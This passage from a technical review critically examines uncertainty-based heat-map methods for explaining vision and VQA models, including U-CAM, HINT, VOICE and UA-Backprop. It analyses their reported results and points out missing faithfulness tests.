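The choice also affects any comparison with human attention maps. The workers who made the VQA-HAT maps saw the correct answer before they sharpened the picture, so a map based on the correct answer might agree better with theirs just because it uses the same information.

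## Do U-CAM's results show more faithful explanations?

U-CAM made several VQA models more accurate and moved their attention closer to the regions that people chose. Patro and colleagues took this as a sign of better explanations, but they did not test whether the maps match what the models used. In their tables, most of the gains appear to come from the extra loss terms, not from the certainty gradients that are central to the method.

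### Where the gains came from

The main experiments, published in 2019, started from a variant of MCB, a 2016 VQA model. On VQA-v1, a standard set of questions about everyday photographs, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.5% with P-GCA, the predictive version, and to 66.3% with A-GCA, the aleatoric one. On VQA-v2, a later set with less bias in its answers, three models scored 1.2 to 2.3 points higher with U-CAM than without it. The best reached 69.2%, compared with 69.5% for the strongest competitor.

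The rank correlation with the human maps in VQA-HAT rose from 0.2790 to 0.3341. That is below even the fixed central map's 0.458, and only slightly above the 0.328 of an earlier method from the same group.

Patro and colleagues also trained versions with only some of the loss terms, which helps show where these gains come from. The table includes a second measure of agreement with people, the earth mover's distance. It reflects how much heat one would have to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other, so lower is better.

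| Added to ordinary training | Accuracy (%) | Rank correlation | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.8 | 0.2790 | 0.3931 |
| Variance equaliser | 64.1 | 0.2832 | 0.3931 |
| Uncertainty distorted loss | 64.4 | 0.2850 | 0.3914 |
| Noisy classification loss | 64.9 | 0.3012 | 0.3805 |
| Noisy loss and variance equaliser | 65.3 | 0.3139 | 0.3851 |
| Noisy loss and distorted loss | 65.9 | 0.3243 | 0.3824 |
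| Full method (P-GCA) | 66.5 | 0.3341 | 0.3721 |

The noisy loss and the distorted loss together account for 2.1 points of the 2.7-point gain in accuracy and 0.0453 of the 0.0551 gain in correlation. That leaves at most 0.6 points of accuracy and 0.0098 of correlation for the variance equaliser and the gradient step combined. The variance equaliser might explain most of this, because adding it to the noisy loss alone raised accuracy by 0.4 points and correlation by 0.0127. Its effect could be smaller when the distorted loss is also used.

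The earth mover's distance results are more favorable to the gradient step. The full method improved the distance by 0.0210, and about half of that gain came after the noisy and distorted losses were in place. But adding either of the other losses to the noisy loss made the distance worse while improving the rank correlation, so the two measures rank the maps differently by how close they are to the human ones.

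All of this assumes that the partial versions leave out the gradient step. The paper isn't clear about whether they do, because in this comparison it describes P-GCA only as the combination of all the losses. No row adds or removes the gradient step alone.

The stacked-attention comparison in the extended version comes closer. There the uncertainty loss added 0.8 points of accuracy and the step to the full method another 0.9, a larger share than in the MCB experiments. The baseline's 58.7% matches the figure Patro and colleagues list elsewhere for the original network, so they may have copied it instead of retraining the network. If so, some of the 0.8-point gain could come from differences in implementation. On a simpler model with no attention, the uncertainty loss added only 0.4 points.

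Neither version reports how much these scores vary when the same model is retrained. The extended version includes a significance test that compares the models' average ranks across a set of scores. P-GCA ranked first and differed significantly from the other methods. The test can show that P-GCA tends to rank higher on those scores, but not whether a gain of 0.6 points would remain after retraining with a new random seed.

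### Does lower uncertainty mean fewer errors?

Patro and colleagues also claim that their uncertainty estimates correspond more closely to mistakes. They took 20,000 random images, ran the model 25 times on each, and plotted predictive uncertainty against classification error. When the model was right, its uncertainty was usually low.

Some of the relationship between error and entropy is built into the measures. U-CAM defines error as log(1/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a wrong answer, so error and entropy depend on the same softmax probabilities.

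| Probability of the correct answer | Entropy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 4.61 |

Entropy and error both rise from the first row to the second, whatever the model has learned. The third row is a confident mistake, with entropy as low as that of the confident correct answer. The plots therefore mainly show how rare such mistakes are. The papers include no correlation coefficient for the plots and no matching plot for the baseline, which readers would need to tell whether the estimates had improved.

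U-CAM's results also show a wider gap between the probabilities of the top two answers, such as "glasses" and "sunglasses". The examples cover ten questions of each of two types. A wider gap is an improvement if the model has become better at telling the answers apart, but a drawback if it has only become more confident.

The extended version also compares the predicted variances, which were lowest (0.0018) when training included the noisy loss based on predictive uncertainty and highest (0.0057) with the distorted loss. The photographs were the same each time. A lower variance may mean that the model extracted more from them, but training can also lower the predicted variance without making any photograph less ambiguous.

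### The missing test

In VQA-X, people marked image regions as visual explanations of answers. The correlation between the maps and these regions rose from 0.3017 for the baseline to 0.3571 for U-CAM's aleatoric version and 0.3718 for its predictive version. Guided Grad-CAM, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' scrambling tests, also scored above the baseline, at 0.3275. So a map can score higher on VQA-X even if it depends very little on the model.

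Neither the main text of the 2019 paper nor the extended version reports a randomisation test, a deletion test or any other test that masks regions and checks the answer. The results on human attention are evidence that U-CAM's maps are plausible, but they don't show whether the maps are more or less faithful than the baseline's.

This gap matters more because the VQA-HAT comparison, according to the extended version, used the model's attention probabilities. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested how well such weights reflect what a VQA model relies on. It masked each region of the image in turn and ranked the regions by how much the score of the predicted answer changed. Attention weights had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with this ranking, while gradients reached 0.48. These figures may not carry over to U-CAM, which used different models. But if U-CAM's attention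 weights are as loosely tied to the answer, they could move much closer to the human maps without the answer depending on different regions.

The same test would work for U-CAM. It would block each cell of the 14 by 14 grid for both the baseline and the retrained model, then check whether the retrained model's map predicts the changes in its answers better than the baseline's map does for the baseline. As with CADA, testing a version with shuffled certainty weights would also help.

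No one appears to have published an independent replication of U-CAM, or a test of whether its maps are faithful, since 2025. The closest recent work, *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026), maps the uncertainty itself rather than training a model to attend to certain regions.

### When random cues work as well as human ones

The masking result comes from research on HINT, a related method. HINT's history is the best reason not to take higher accuracy as evidence that a model uses the image better.

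HINT (human importance-aware network tuning) uses the VQA-HAT maps during training. Its base model receives a list of boxes around detected objects. Each box gets two importance scores. The first compares the human map's average heat inside the box with its average heat outside. The second is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the box's features. Training adds a penalty whenever the two scores rank a pair of boxes in opposite orders.

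Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a version of the VQA data in which the common answers differ between training and testing. The most frequent answer to "What sport…?" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a model that guesses from the wording does badly. HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7%, using human maps for only about 6% of the data, and raised the correlation between gradient maps and human maps from −0.09 to 0.18. When they instead trained the attention weights to match the human maps, accuracy was 39.4%. They concluded that HINT made the model give correct answers for the right reasons.

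Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with deliberately bad cues. In one version they reversed the human scores, so the model learned to rely on the regions people had ignored. In two others they used random scores, fixed in one and redrawn on every pass through the data in the other. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

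| Cues in training | Test accuracy (%) | Training accuracy (%) | Correlation with human maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 84.0 | 0.011 |
| Human | 48.2 | 73.9 | 0.102 |
| Reversed human | 48.0 | 71.2 | −0.005 |
| Fixed random | 48.1 | 72.0 | 0.051 |
| Changing random | 48.1 | 71.9 | 0.057 |
| None, but with a penalty on every answer | 48.9 | 78.0 | −0.105 |

The differences among the four HINT versions were not statistically significant, and the versions were right and wrong on largely the same questions. A second method, SCR, showed the same pattern.

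Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, which means anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. "No" is more common than "yes" in the VQA-CP training set and less common in the test set. A penalty that disturbs training weakens the model's tendency to answer "no", whichever image regions the penalty points to. With human cues, accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2%, but on counting questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects, it rose only from 12.0% to 13.8%. The last row of the table supports this account. For that test, they used no cues and, on 1% of the training questions, pushed the model towards a score of zero for every possible answer. Accuracy rose by nearly nine points, while agreement with people fell.

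The version with human cues agreed with people most, so the cues did affect the maps. But for 70% of that version's correct answers, the region to which the answer was most sensitive was not among the three most relevant ones. Random cues, which contain no information about where people looked, improved agreement roughly half as much as the human cues did.

### When grounding does help

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) later found that human maps can improve a VQA model after all. It trained the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, give uncertain answers from the unimportant regions alone, keep its output the same when unimportant regions changed, and produce a gradient map that agreed with the human one. On computer-generated scenes where the mix of answers differed from training, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random maps in place of the human ones,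 it fell to 33.3%, so this time the content of the maps mattered.

The maps did not become more human-like: their average correlation with the human maps was 0.29 before and 0.23 after. Training only for uncertainty on unimportant regions raised accuracy to 38.3% and cut the correlation to 0.09. Unlike U-CAM's objective, this one uses human maps and makes the model less certain rather than more. Still, the result shows that an uncertainty term can improve a model's accuracy while making its maps less like human ones.

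Ying and colleagues also examined 4 million predictions and measured how faithful each explanation was by keeping or removing the regions it ranked highest. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was correct about 90% of the time when the explanation agreed best with people, and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful explanations, agreement with people was essentially unrelated to correctness. U-CAM's higher agreement with people would therefore be much more meaningful if Patro and colleagues had also tested faithfulness.

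Poor inputs may explain some of the earlier disappointing results. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the object detector supplied everything needed for the answer in only 30% of their training questions. If the detector mistakes a cow for something else, training the model to rely on that box teaches it to use incorrect information. When they added the missing information to the training data and matched boxes to the human annotations by content as well as position, the benefit of VisFIS on questions with shifted answers grew from 0.9 to 3.3 points. They saw no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, perhaps because its questions refer less directly to particular objects and its annotations are sparser.

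Reich and Schultz's second study that year, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), tested whether a right answer implies that the model used the right part of the picture. On a test with shifted answers, one standard model answered 44.6% of the questions correctly. It answered only 14.9% both correctly and with proper grounding, meaning that it relied on the relevant objects. The other 29.7%, two-thirds of its correct answers, came without good grounding. When they changed the object in the model's input, for example from a cat to a dog, but kept the question the same, accuracy fell from 40.1% to 16.3%.

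### What carries over to U-CAM

Unlike HINT, U-CAM doesn't use human attention maps in training, so its higher correlation with VQA-HAT isn't simply the training goal measured again. But Shrestha and colleagues obtained higher agreement from random cues, so an increase without human guidance doesn't show that the intended mechanism caused it.

Their explanation of the accuracy gains fits U-CAM less well. Forgetting which answers are common helps on VQA-CP, where the common answers differ between training and test, but in their experiments it lowered accuracy on ordinary data. Training HINT on the questions with human maps reduced accuracy on VQA-v2 from 64.4% to 61.3%. U-CAM improved accuracy on ordinary VQA data, so it probably did not work by making the model forget the common answers.

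U-CAM's accuracy gain could also plausibly come from a more general kind of regularisation. U-CAM adds random noise to the logits and changes the gradients, and either could reduce overfitting even if the certainty weights fell on arbitrary regions. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy alongside test accuracy. Lower training accuracy with higher test accuracy would suggest regularisation, but the U-CAM papers report only test accuracy. The gains by question type, 2.5 points on yes/no questions and 1.1 on counting questions, are at least compatible with regularisation.

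### Certain about the wrong thing

Even if the gradient step works as Patro and colleagues intended, it could strengthen a shortcut, like the water in the boat photographs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes such a shortcut in a classifier that learned to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. Every picture had a watermark in the bottom right corner, usually bolder when the person was smiling, and heat maps showed that the classifier had learned to use it. For one unsmiling face, the mouth correctly counted towards "not smiling", while a bold watermark counted against it.

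*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls this a shortcut, because the model bases its decision on a feature that is correlated with the label but irrelevant to the task. Shortcuts often score well on any measure of certainty. Suppose 95% of images with a watermark show a smile, while the mouth, which is sometimes blurred or half hidden, allows a correct guess 80% of the time. The remaining entropy is 0.20 for the watermark and 0.50 for the mouth, so a method that favours regions that reduce uncertainty would favour the watermark.

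If U-CAM strengthened the model's reliance on the watermark, it would make the model worse, but a map that highlighted the watermarked corner would still be faithful and might alert a careful viewer to the problem. The map would not be a completely reliable warning, though. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarks, concludes that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than on how informative it is for the task.

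The best reply relies on epistemic uncertainty. Both the mouth and the watermark predict the label in the training pictures, so some versions of the model might learn one and some the other. On a smiling face with a faint watermark, these versions would disagree, and predictive uncertainty would rise. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) partly supports this. In its experiments with small groups of networks, this disagreement appeared only when the shortcut was strong. With weaker shortcuts, the uncertainty could look much the same as with no shortcut.

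This reply helps U-CAM less than it would help a system that checks new images. U-CAM computes its certainty weights only during training, when the watermark and the smile nearly always go together, so few images would make the versions disagree. The versions also all come from one network, through dropout, so if that network has come to depend on the watermark, most of them probably do too.

Patro and colleagues could fairly answer that their models' attention moved towards the regions people chose, which one would not expect if the method mainly amplified marks in the corner. That is a reasonable point about visible shortcuts, at least on average, but it doesn't cover reliance on the wording of the question, which can make a model certain regardless of where in the image it attends.

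## What else can uncertainty add to a heat map?

U-CAM uses uncertainty to change what a model learns. Most other work on heat maps and uncertainty starts from a trained model and has one of three aims: to measure how much a map varies between plausible versions of the model, to give more weight to evidence that seems certain, or to show which parts of an image contribute to the model's uncertainty. The resulting pictures are easy to confuse because all of them are labelled "uncertainty". A region where the map varies does not necessarily contribute to the model's uncertainty, and neither a map of the variation nor a map of the sources of uncertainty explains the model's answer.

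### Drawing the map many times

A network retrained from different random starting weights may give the same answers but different heat maps. *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks* (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) measures this variation in three steps.

1. Produce many versions of a network. They compared four ways of doing this: training several networks separately (an ensemble), switching off random units (Monte Carlo dropout), switching off random connections (DropConnect), and learning a range of values for each weight and drawing from it (Flipout).
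2. Draw a heat map for each version.
3. At every pixel, calculate the mean of the maps, their spread (the standard deviation), and the coefficient of variation, which is the spread divided by the mean.

They used small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and FER+, a set of faces labelled with eight expressions. They made the maps with guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, not Grad-CAM. In their example images, the guided backpropagation maps varied less from version to version than the Integrated Gradients maps, and they concluded that guided backpropagation gives useful and highly confident explanations with any of the four sampling methods.

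Guided backpropagation's maps may be stable because of a fault in the method. In Adebayo and colleagues' scrambling tests, it produced nearly the same map even for a network with random weights. If it mostly traces edges in the image, it will also produce nearly the same map for every plausible version of a trained network. In another experiment on FER+, Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro explained the correct expression instead of the predicted one, and the guided backpropagation maps barely changed. They suggest that averaging hid the difference or that most versions had predicted the correct expression anyway, but edge tracing would also explain the result.

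The coefficient of variation is also awkward to read as a heat map, because it can be high for pixels that hardly matter. A pixel with values of 9 and 11 in two versions has a mean of 10 and a spread of 1, so its coefficient is 0.1. A background pixel with values of 0 and 0.2 has a coefficient of 1, although both versions give it little importance.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro did test their maps by removal. They ran the insertion and deletion tests twice, once with the pixels ranked by the mean map and once with them ranked by the spread. The table gives the results for Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10, averaged over the ten classes.

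| Method | Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Mean | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Guided backpropagation | Spread | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | Mean | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | Spread | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The more stable method did better on deletion and worse on insertion, so stability did not predict which method would do better overall. Ranking pixels by their spread works about as well as ranking them by their mean. The pixels that vary most across versions seem to be largely the ones that matter most, probably because large values have more room to vary. A viewer who discounted every pixel with a large spread would therefore discount much of the evidence that the network used.

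### Why a stable map can be wrong

Sampling can't reveal a mistake that a method makes every time, because it only measures variation between versions. In the earlier four-cell example, the feature map is 4, 1, 1 and 2 and the gradients are 0, 0, 1 and 3. Suppose a second version of the network has the same feature map but gradients of 0, 0, 1.2 and 2.8. The average gradient is 1 in both, so Grad-CAM produces the same map twice. The spread is zero everywhere, even though the brightest cell is one that neither version used.

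An unstable map can also be right, because equally good versions of a classifier may rely on different evidence, such as a ship's hull or the water around it. The average of their maps would highlight both regions, which may describe the group but not either version. A large spread can therefore mean that the versions use different evidence or that the heat map method is erratic, and you can't tell which from the spread alone.

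### Averaging before or after the ReLU

In *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection*, Ridwan (2025) applied the same idea to Grad-CAM on chest X-rays of children. A ResNet-50 classified each X-ray as normal or pneumonia, and Ridwan used Monte Carlo dropout to generate 20 Grad-CAM maps per image. The mean of the 20 maps is the "Bayesian" heat map, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty map.

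Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and Ridwan's formula does this to each map before averaging. The order of these two steps can change the result. The table shows one cell in two versions of a network.

| Contribution in each version | Average contribution | Heat if the ReLU comes after averaging | Heat if the ReLU comes before averaging | Spread after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
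| 2 and −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 and −5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the cell counts for pneumonia in one version and equally against it in the other. Its average contribution is 0, but the heat map gives it a value of 1. In the third row, the versions differ just as much in how strongly the cell counts against pneumonia, but the uncertainty map shows perfect agreement.

Applying the ReLU before averaging can only add heat. If a cell's contribution follows a bell curve centered on zero, its average heat is about 0.4 times the standard deviation, so a cell that contributes nothing on average looks hotter the more its contribution varies between versions. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theorem, this effect produces the heat in the unused half of an image. It also conflicts with Ridwan's description of the map, in which more certain regions should be brighter. Averaging the signed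 maps first and then applying the ReLU once would avoid this.

Ridwan's main result is that map uncertainty in "critical regions" was high for 83% of false positives, compared with 12% of true positives. The paper doesn't define "critical regions", and the number of cases behind these percentages is unclear. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply only eight false positives among 320 test images, and 83% of eight is not a whole number. A confusion matrix for 624 images lists 36 false positives, so the 83% could be 30 of those 36.

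If the figures come from the larger set, the warning could be useful. It would apply to about 76 of the 420 positive predictions, and 30 of those would be wrong, compared with six of the other 344. But the comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, the model's own probability. False positives may be the cases where the model was unsure, and a probability near 0.5 would show that without any maps.

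Ridwan did not test the maps for faithfulness. The paper lists training on shuffled labels as a future check and says the maps were not compared with regions marked by experts.

### Uncertainty from rival classes

A map's uncertainty can also be measured with a single fixed network. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) did this in *VOICE* by asking why the network predicted class P rather than another class Q, for many choices of Q.

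1. Run the image through the network to get the prediction P.
2. Take every class Q with a probability above 0.00001. For each, use a loss that compares P with Q in place of the class score, and draw a Grad-CAM map from it.
3. Calculate the variance of these maps at each pixel. The result is the uncertainty map.

VOICE uses cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, so when Q is the label, the gradient of the loss with respect to each class score is that class's probability, minus 1 for Q itself. These probabilities don't depend on the choice of Q, so before the ReLU, the contrast maps differ only by the ordinary Grad-CAM map for Q, and their variance is the variance of those ordinary maps. The uncertainty map is therefore bright where the Grad-CAM maps for the candidate classes differ. A class with a probability of 0.00002 counts as much as one with a probability of 0.4, and an unsure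 network will usually have more classes above the threshold.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib reasoned that an explanation deserves less trust if it overlaps with its own uncertainty map. They measured the overlap (intersection over union, or IoU) on 500 ImageNet photographs with six networks. The table gives the averages for Grad-CAM.

| Network | Overlap when the network was right | Overlap when it was wrong |
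|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.533 | 0.624 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.716 | 0.788 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.723 | 0.830 |
| VGG-16 | 0.394 | 0.523 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.589 | 0.786 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.715 | 0.752 |

The overlap was higher for wrong answers in every network, but no single cut-off would separate wrong answers from right ones in all of them, because VGG-16 had less overlap when it was wrong than ResNet-18 had when it was right. The uncertainty was also more spread out across the image when the network was wrong, for all six networks and all four explanation methods tested.

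The exceptions come from the Swin Transformer. With Grad-CAM++, its overlap was 0.211 for right answers and 0.181 for wrong ones, and guided backpropagation showed a similar reversal. Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute this to enlarging a 7 by 7 grid, which spreads heat across neighbouring pixels, and the Grad-CAM++ difference does change direction when they count only the hotter pixels. But ResNet-18 and DenseNet-169 also end in 7 by 7 grids for images of this size, and neither showed the reversal.

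Adding noise to a photograph of a spoonbill gradually reduced the overlap for Grad-CAM while VGG-16 was still giving the right answer, although the noise should have made the network less certain. On a larger set of degraded images, the VOICE measures were compared with the log-likelihood, a standard measure of how well the predicted probabilities fit the correct answers. They followed it for blur and low contrast, but less well for heavy JPEG compression when the network was wrong.

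These comparisons test whether the measures can warn of errors, not whether Grad-CAM highlighted the regions the network used or whether changing the "uncertain" regions would change the answer.

### Weighting a map by confidence

Suppose a classifier's score for "boat" is 7, of which the hull contributes 3 and the water 4. The classifier's uncertainty is fairly low for the hull and much higher for the water, so someone multiplies the contributions by certainty weights of 0.9 and 0.3.

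| | Hull | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 3 | 4 |
| Certainty weight | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Weighted map | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Score after removing only this region | 4 | 3 |

The water mattered more, but it now ranks well below the hull. A viewer would conclude that the classifier relied mainly on the boat. The order reverses whenever the ratio of the certainty weights (here 3) is larger than the ratio of the contributions (here 1.33). A deletion test would detect the mistake, because removing the water first lowers the score to 3, while removing the hull first lowers it only to 4.

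As with CADA's certainty maps, the result is most misleading when an uncertain region caused a mistake. Displaying the contributions and the certainty as separate maps preserves both kinds of information.

*Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (Kose, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) used a milder form of weighting for networks that detect faked videos of faces. The researchers drew many versions of each detector, scaled Grad-CAM's weights for each version by its confidence in its answer, and averaged the results. Each version has one confidence value for the whole image, so the scaling doesn't change how regions rank within that version's heat map.

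Weighting by confidence can still change how regions rank when the versions are combined. Suppose one version has a confidence of 0.9 and relies only on the mouth, which contributes 4, while another has a confidence of 0.6 and relies only on the cheek, which contributes 5. The plain averages are 2 for the mouth and 2.5 for the cheek. With confidence weighting, they become 1.8 and 1.5, so the mouth ranks first. But the system's answer averages the versions equally, so the plain average better matches what the system used.

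The printed formula may also favour the wrong versions. It uses the same symbol for a version's confidence and for the output whose gradient it calculates. If both are the probability p of the chosen answer, then with two classes the gradient contains a factor of p(1 − p), which shrinks as the network becomes confident. Multiplying this factor by the confidence p gives the version a total weight of p²(1 − p).

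| Confidence p | Factor in the gradient, p(1 − p) | Total weight, p²(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 0.67 | 0.222 | 0.148 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A version that is 67% confident would then count about 15 times as much as one that is 99% confident. Taking the gradient of the raw class score, as Grad-CAM normally does, would remove this effect.

The formula sensibly applies the ReLU only after averaging. But it averages the weights separately and multiplies them by a single set of feature maps, even though the feature maps in these networks also vary between versions.

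Kose and colleagues judged the maps by eye, describing the confidence-weighted ones as more diffuse, with blobs in the middle of the face. They also retrained detectors on faces with parts removed. When the lower half of the face was missing, accuracy fell on fakes from a generator that mainly alters the mouth, which suggests that this region is useful for detecting them. But they chose the regions themselves and didn't check whether the maps predicted the drop in accuracy. The sampled detector can also be a different model from the original. Converting one detector, EfficientNet, into a version suitable for sampling reduced its accuracy from 99.4% to 90.9%, so a map of the new version may not explain the old one.

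### Which pixels make the model unsure?

A map of the uncertainty itself should highlight the parts of an image that make the prediction uncertain, such as a smudge that makes a 3 look like an 8, even if the smudge isn't the main reason for the answer.

The simplest method is to calculate the entropy of the averaged prediction and take its gradient with respect to each pixel, which is how Kose and colleagues drew their uncertainty maps. This fails when the model is most uncertain, which is when the map would be most useful. With two classes, entropy peaks when each has a probability of 0.5, and the gradient at a peak is zero, so the map is blank. When the model is nearly undecided, the gradient is tiny and the display would magnify it.

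Wang's UA-Backprop (2023) avoids this by dividing up the amount of uncertainty instead of measuring its slope. It can trace total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, but the main experiments use epistemic uncertainty. They calculate it from an ensemble of five networks, as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

1. Divide the uncertainty among the classes. Entropy is already a sum with one term per class, so each class's share is its own term.
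2. For each network, pass the shares from the probabilities back to the class scores. Most of a class's share usually goes to its own score. The rest goes to the other scores, because softmax makes each probability depend on all of them.
3. For each class score, draw an ordinary attribution map and rescale it so that its pixels add up to 1. Multiply the map by the share that the score received.
4. Add up the maps for all the classes and average over the networks.

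Suppose one network gives "boat" a probability of 0.9 and "shed" 0.1, and another gives the reverse. The average prediction is 0.5 for each, with an entropy of 0.69, and each network's own entropy is 0.33. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore about 0.37. After averaging over the two networks, each class holds half of it, or 0.184. If the map for "boat" puts 80% of its heat on a grey shape and 20% on the fog around it, and the map for "shed" puts 30% on the shape and 70% on the fog, the results are

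- shape: 0.184 × (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.20
- fog: 0.184 × (0.2 + 0.7) = 0.17

The two values add up to the original 0.37. Wang calls this property completeness and presents it as an advantage, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty is in the right place. Any maps that add up to 1, even random ones, would preserve the total. The third step uses FullGrad, which combines the gradients of the pixels with those of the network's biases, so errors in FullGrad's maps carry over to the uncertainty map.

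All the values are also positive by design, on the reasoning that every part of an image is imperfect. The map therefore can't show where part of an image reduces the classifier's uncertainty, as the sharp outline of a mast might.

### Testing uncertainty maps by repairing the image

UA-Backprop has been tested more directly than any other method in this section. The first test was a removal test that measured uncertainty instead of the class score. Wang blurred the pixels that the map ranked highest in the 500 most uncertain images from each of three datasets, and in 100 handwritten digits from a fourth. If those pixels caused the uncertainty, blurring them should reduce it.

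The table shows the largest reduction in uncertainty after blurring up to 5% of the pixels, as a fraction of the original uncertainty. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last column also includes results for blurring up to 2% of the pixels.

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Average of 2% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
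| UA-Backprop | 0.850 | 0.848 | 0.302 | 0.758 | 0.607 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.515 | 0.971 | 0.318 | 0.896 | 0.581 |
| FullGrad | 0.869 | 0.772 | 0.274 | 0.709 | 0.574 |
| Plain gradient | 0.741 | 0.798 | 0.276 | 0.705 | 0.541 |

UA-Backprop has the best average, but some other method beats it in each of the four single-dataset columns, and its advantage over plain FullGrad is small. The comparison lacks a random ranking, which matters because the test favours large reductions in uncertainty. For each image, it chooses the blur strength that leaves the least uncertainty, then records the best result reached during blurring. Lower uncertainty after blurring also doesn't mean that the answer became correct.

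In the second test, Wang planted a cause of uncertainty in each image by replacing a 10 by 10 patch, about a tenth of the image, with the same patch from a training image. Wang then kept the 200 images in each dataset whose uncertainty rose most. The average IoU between the planted patch and the box with the most heat was 0.311 for UA-Backprop, 0.289 for FullGrad and 0.169 for the plain gradient. The IoU was above 0.5 in 26% of images for UA-Backprop and 23% for FullGrad.

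This is good evidence that the maps contain some information about where uncertainty comes from, and that they usually miss the planted cause. Some misses may be reasonable, because a strange patch can also make its surroundings harder to interpret.

### Using the uncertainty map as attention

Wang also used the uncertainty maps to train better classifiers. Multiplying the features by 1 − M, where M is the uncertainty map, would weaken the uncertain regions but favour empty background, which has little uncertainty because it has little effect. The method therefore uses

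A = (1 − M) × M

and multiplies the features by 1 + αA during training, with α normally set to 0.2. A is 0 when M is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when M is 0.5. The intention is to strengthen informative regions without strengthening the most troublesome ones.

The map's scaling may defeat this purpose. If its values sum to 1 over all pixels, as in step 3 of UA-Backprop, the average value in a 32 by 32 image is about 0.001. For values that small, 1 − M is practically 1 and A is practically M, so the most uncertain regions get the largest boost.

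Wang trained small networks on 500 to 4,000 images per dataset, with five runs for each setting.

| Training | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 90.78 | 31.62 | 12.02 | 60.64 | 48.77 |
| Integrated Gradients map | 91.98 | 34.43 | 11.89 | 64.31 | 50.65 |
| UA-Backprop map | 91.95 | 36.48 | 12.12 | 65.13 | 51.42 |

The average gain is 2.65 percentage points. The text gives this as 6%, which is closer to the relative improvement of 5.4%. The other uncertainty maps, used in the same way, had averages between 49.29% and 50.65%, so all of them did better than no attention.

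It is doubtful that the gain comes from directing the network to the right places. With α at 0.2, no feature can increase by more than 5%, yet accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost five points. Raising α to as much as ten times that value gave accuracies between 35.2% and 38.4%, with no clear trend. The type of uncertainty also mattered little, since aleatoric maps gave 37.4% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than epistemic maps. As with CADA, the obvious comparison with shuffled maps is missing. The gain also shrank with more data. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, UA-Backprop raised accuracy from 55.1% to 57.6%, while Integrated Gradients reached 58.4%.

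Whatever its cause, the gain belongs to a retrained classifier, so it can't show that the uncertainty maps were faithful to the original ensemble.

### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

A model can be uncertain because it has no useful evidence or because it has good evidence for two answers. In both cases it may give each answer a probability of 0.5. *Visualizing Uncertainty*, published in June 2026, separates these two kinds of uncertainty and draws a map of each.

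Its classifiers produce an amount of evidence for each class, which can't be negative, in place of ordinary class scores. Let eₖ be the evidence for class k, K the number of classes, and S the total evidence plus K. Then

- belief in class k: bₖ = eₖ/S
- vacuity, or missing evidence: u = K/S

The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1. Dissonance, or conflicting evidence, is high when the beliefs for several classes are strong and similar. Here are three cases with two classes.

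| Evidence for boat | Evidence for shed | Belief in boat | Belief in shed | Vacuity | Probability of boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The first two rows have the same probabilities, and therefore the same entropy, but the first is a case of missing evidence and the second of conflicting evidence. Distinguishing the two is an advantage of the approach for whole images, but it is difficult to turn these numbers into maps.

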